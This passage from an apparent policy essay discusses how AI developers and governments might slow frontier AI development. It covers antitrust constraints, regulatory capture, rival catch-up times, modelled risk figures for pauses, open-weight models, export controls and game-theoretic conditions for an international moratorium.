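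An agreement to slow down is much riskier legally, because it directly limits what companies produce and how quickly they improve it. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrict each other's research. AI companies could argue that they would be delaying a dangerous product instead of a protective one, but that defense has a weakness. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, such bidding led to unsafe work. The court held that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and the case for slowing the AI race rests on that kind of argument.

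White House support doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity just because officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices. The companies that signed the accord can meet to discuss how to audit their models, but they would take a serious legal risk by using those meetings to agree on release dates or training budgets.

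Each company is free to pause on its own, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down. They would not need an exemption from competition law to obey it. For an agreement among the companies themselves, supporters of coordination propose a narrow exemption that covers only safety measures and requires government supervision. The Defense Production Act already has a similar provision, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against competition lawsuits. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would do, and the agreement expires after five years. The government used this provision to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. An American exemption would not protect companies from competition law in Europe, where they also sell their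 models.

### Do common rules protect the leading companies?

Critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading companies of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules to serve themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that he has been accused of this for supporting regulation.

Large companies can spread the cost of evaluators, tests and risk assessments over billions in revenue, and newcomers can't. A speed limit may also keep companies in their current order. If every developer could use only 5% of its computing power to improve its models, a company with a million chips could use 50,000, while one with 100,000 could use only 5,000. The smaller company could no longer catch up by putting most of its chips into research. A limit on the absolute number of chips would treat newcomers better, but the largest companies would have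 more reason to oppose it.

A company seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei instead wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would also affect Anthropic before any newcomer.

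The charge is harder to dismiss for an agreement between companies than for a law. Developers that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use those talks to avoid competing on price or quality. A supervised, temporary exemption reduces this danger, but officials who depend on the companies for technical knowledge may supervise them poorly.

### Rivals outside the rule

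An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American discoveries and from *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

Gan shows why copying makes the catch-up time longer than the lead. Suppose a rival is six months behind, moves as fast as the leader, and gets 80% of its progress from copying. Once the leader stops, the rival gradually runs out of work to copy and has to rely on its own research. By Gan's formula, it needs about 12 months to close the gap, while a rival that copied nothing would need six.

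The one-year estimate is a judgment, and the United States has less time if Chinese developers do more of their own research than the AI Futures Project thinks. American companies can also use that year only once, and they have less of it whenever they let the gap with Chinese developers shrink.

### Spending a one-year lead

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government with a one-year lead can keep two promises to its citizens at once: that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling, and that no stage of development will be more than a year late.

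In Gan's example, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months, even if a developer used all its computing power for safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on safety alone would not be enough.

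The developer also has to build the models. Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the normal path of development. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow that path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under this plan, the government can guarantee both promises if safety research is at least about 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

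Under the strict version of this plan, customers would get no service for the first two years and would lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the plan with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so a government could not know in advance which version it needed.

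The 8% also leaves out the danger from the rival's own systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes it, and some rules then do more harm than good:

| Rule for the leading country | Risk from its own systems, with no rival | Total risk with a rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Older models for research | 68% | 87% |

These two rules slow the leader most in the final stages, when AI is most dangerous, so the rival can catch up and add its own danger then. If the leader instead limits capability research to 5% of its computing power throughout and puts 25% into safety, the total risk falls to 41%. A year's pause for safety research at the start reduces it to 29%. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late, when stronger AI can help with safety research. Gan's results suggest that this is good advice only if the rival is slowing down too.

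A leading country with a foreign rival also can't use the speed that would be best if only its own developers were racing. That speed produced the 6% risk in Gan's race between three developers, but at that speed the foreign rival overtakes the leading country after about 14 months.

All these totals assume that whoever first builds AI better than human experts in every field can end the danger from the other country's systems. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7% under that assumption. It rises to 79% if the leader can't end that danger, because the follower would finish its own less careful program.

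### Open-weight models

A limit is hard to enforce on an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download and run it. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and users can remove its safeguards. A rule therefore has to apply before release, and the United States can impose one only on developers within its reach. Axios notes that open-weight models are catching up and spreading advanced abilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

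Foreign open-weight models could also undermine a waiting period. Suppose American companies have to wait nine months before using their own new models for research, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only six months behind. An American company could then download a Chinese model better than any of its own that it was allowed to use. The AI Futures Project's version would prevent this, because it covers every model trained in the previous nine months, whoever made it. Auditors would have to check which models researchers were using.

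Slowing the American frontier would reduce the problem somewhat, since foreign developers would have weaker models to distill and steal.

### Export controls

A government can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. Amodei argues that the United States can regulate its own companies without losing to China if it blocks exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stops Chinese developers from renting foreign data centers, and protects American models from theft and distillation. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to do this.

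Gan compares several ways to slow the follower. The last column shows the total risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead:

| Change | Months the follower needs to catch up | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| It copies half as quickly | 14.9 | 18% |

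Chip controls mainly slow the follower's own research, while better security limits copying. In these examples, security gains the most time, though Gan does not estimate how hard any of the changes would be to achieve. A company can improve its security without waiting for an export law.

Critics of chip controls argue that the controls push China to develop its own chips, and that smuggling and rented machines weaken their effect. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had strengthened Chinese competitors. He has a commercial interest in selling to China, but delaying China temporarily would not be worthwhile if the controls left it with an independent chip industry that the United States could no longer restrict.

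Controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. In Gan's agreement game, the two countries expect equal shares of control if the race resumes, and the pause can last 18.9 months. If the leader instead expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the pause can last only 10.8 months. But a follower with less computing power also needs longer to catch up after cheating, which gives inspectors more time. Whether controls help an agreement therefore depends on whether they mainly slow a secret breakout or mainly convince the weaker side that it would be giving up its last chance by agreeing.

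### When would two countries choose to stop?

Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that no country would keep to one, because each would gain by racing while others stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states to test this claim. In the model, a state that pauses is completely safe, while one that races has a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how costly each state thinks a catastrophe would be, which state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain they are that superintelligence is possible.

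A state has less reason to keep to a pause when the winner gets much more than the loser. As a simplified case, suppose two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if both pause, while a state that races alone has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the loser gets nothing, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A state will then keep to the pause if *C* is at least about 2.3, meaning it thinks a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as a win would be good. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, pausing together is worth 0.75, and *C* needs to be only about 0.7.

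The paper finds four possible situations:

| Situation | Result | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each will pause if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The laggard fears a catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than a catastrophe, especially when they are level |

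Inspectors are most useful in the trust situation, where both states want to stop but neither is sure the other will. In a preemption situation, the states would also need penalties or a smaller prize.

According to the paper, there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that room is growing as more people fear losing control of AI. The paper cites open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. This is weak evidence about how governments will act. American voters may worry about AI while their president rejects limits, and the poll doesn't measure the views of China's leaders.

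The US and Chinese governments are still far from agreeing to a pause. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either check what the other was training.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what the United States should do in the meantime. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would slow American companies by law, keep the export controls and seek cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants an immediate pause, followed by negotiations. If China still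 chose to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
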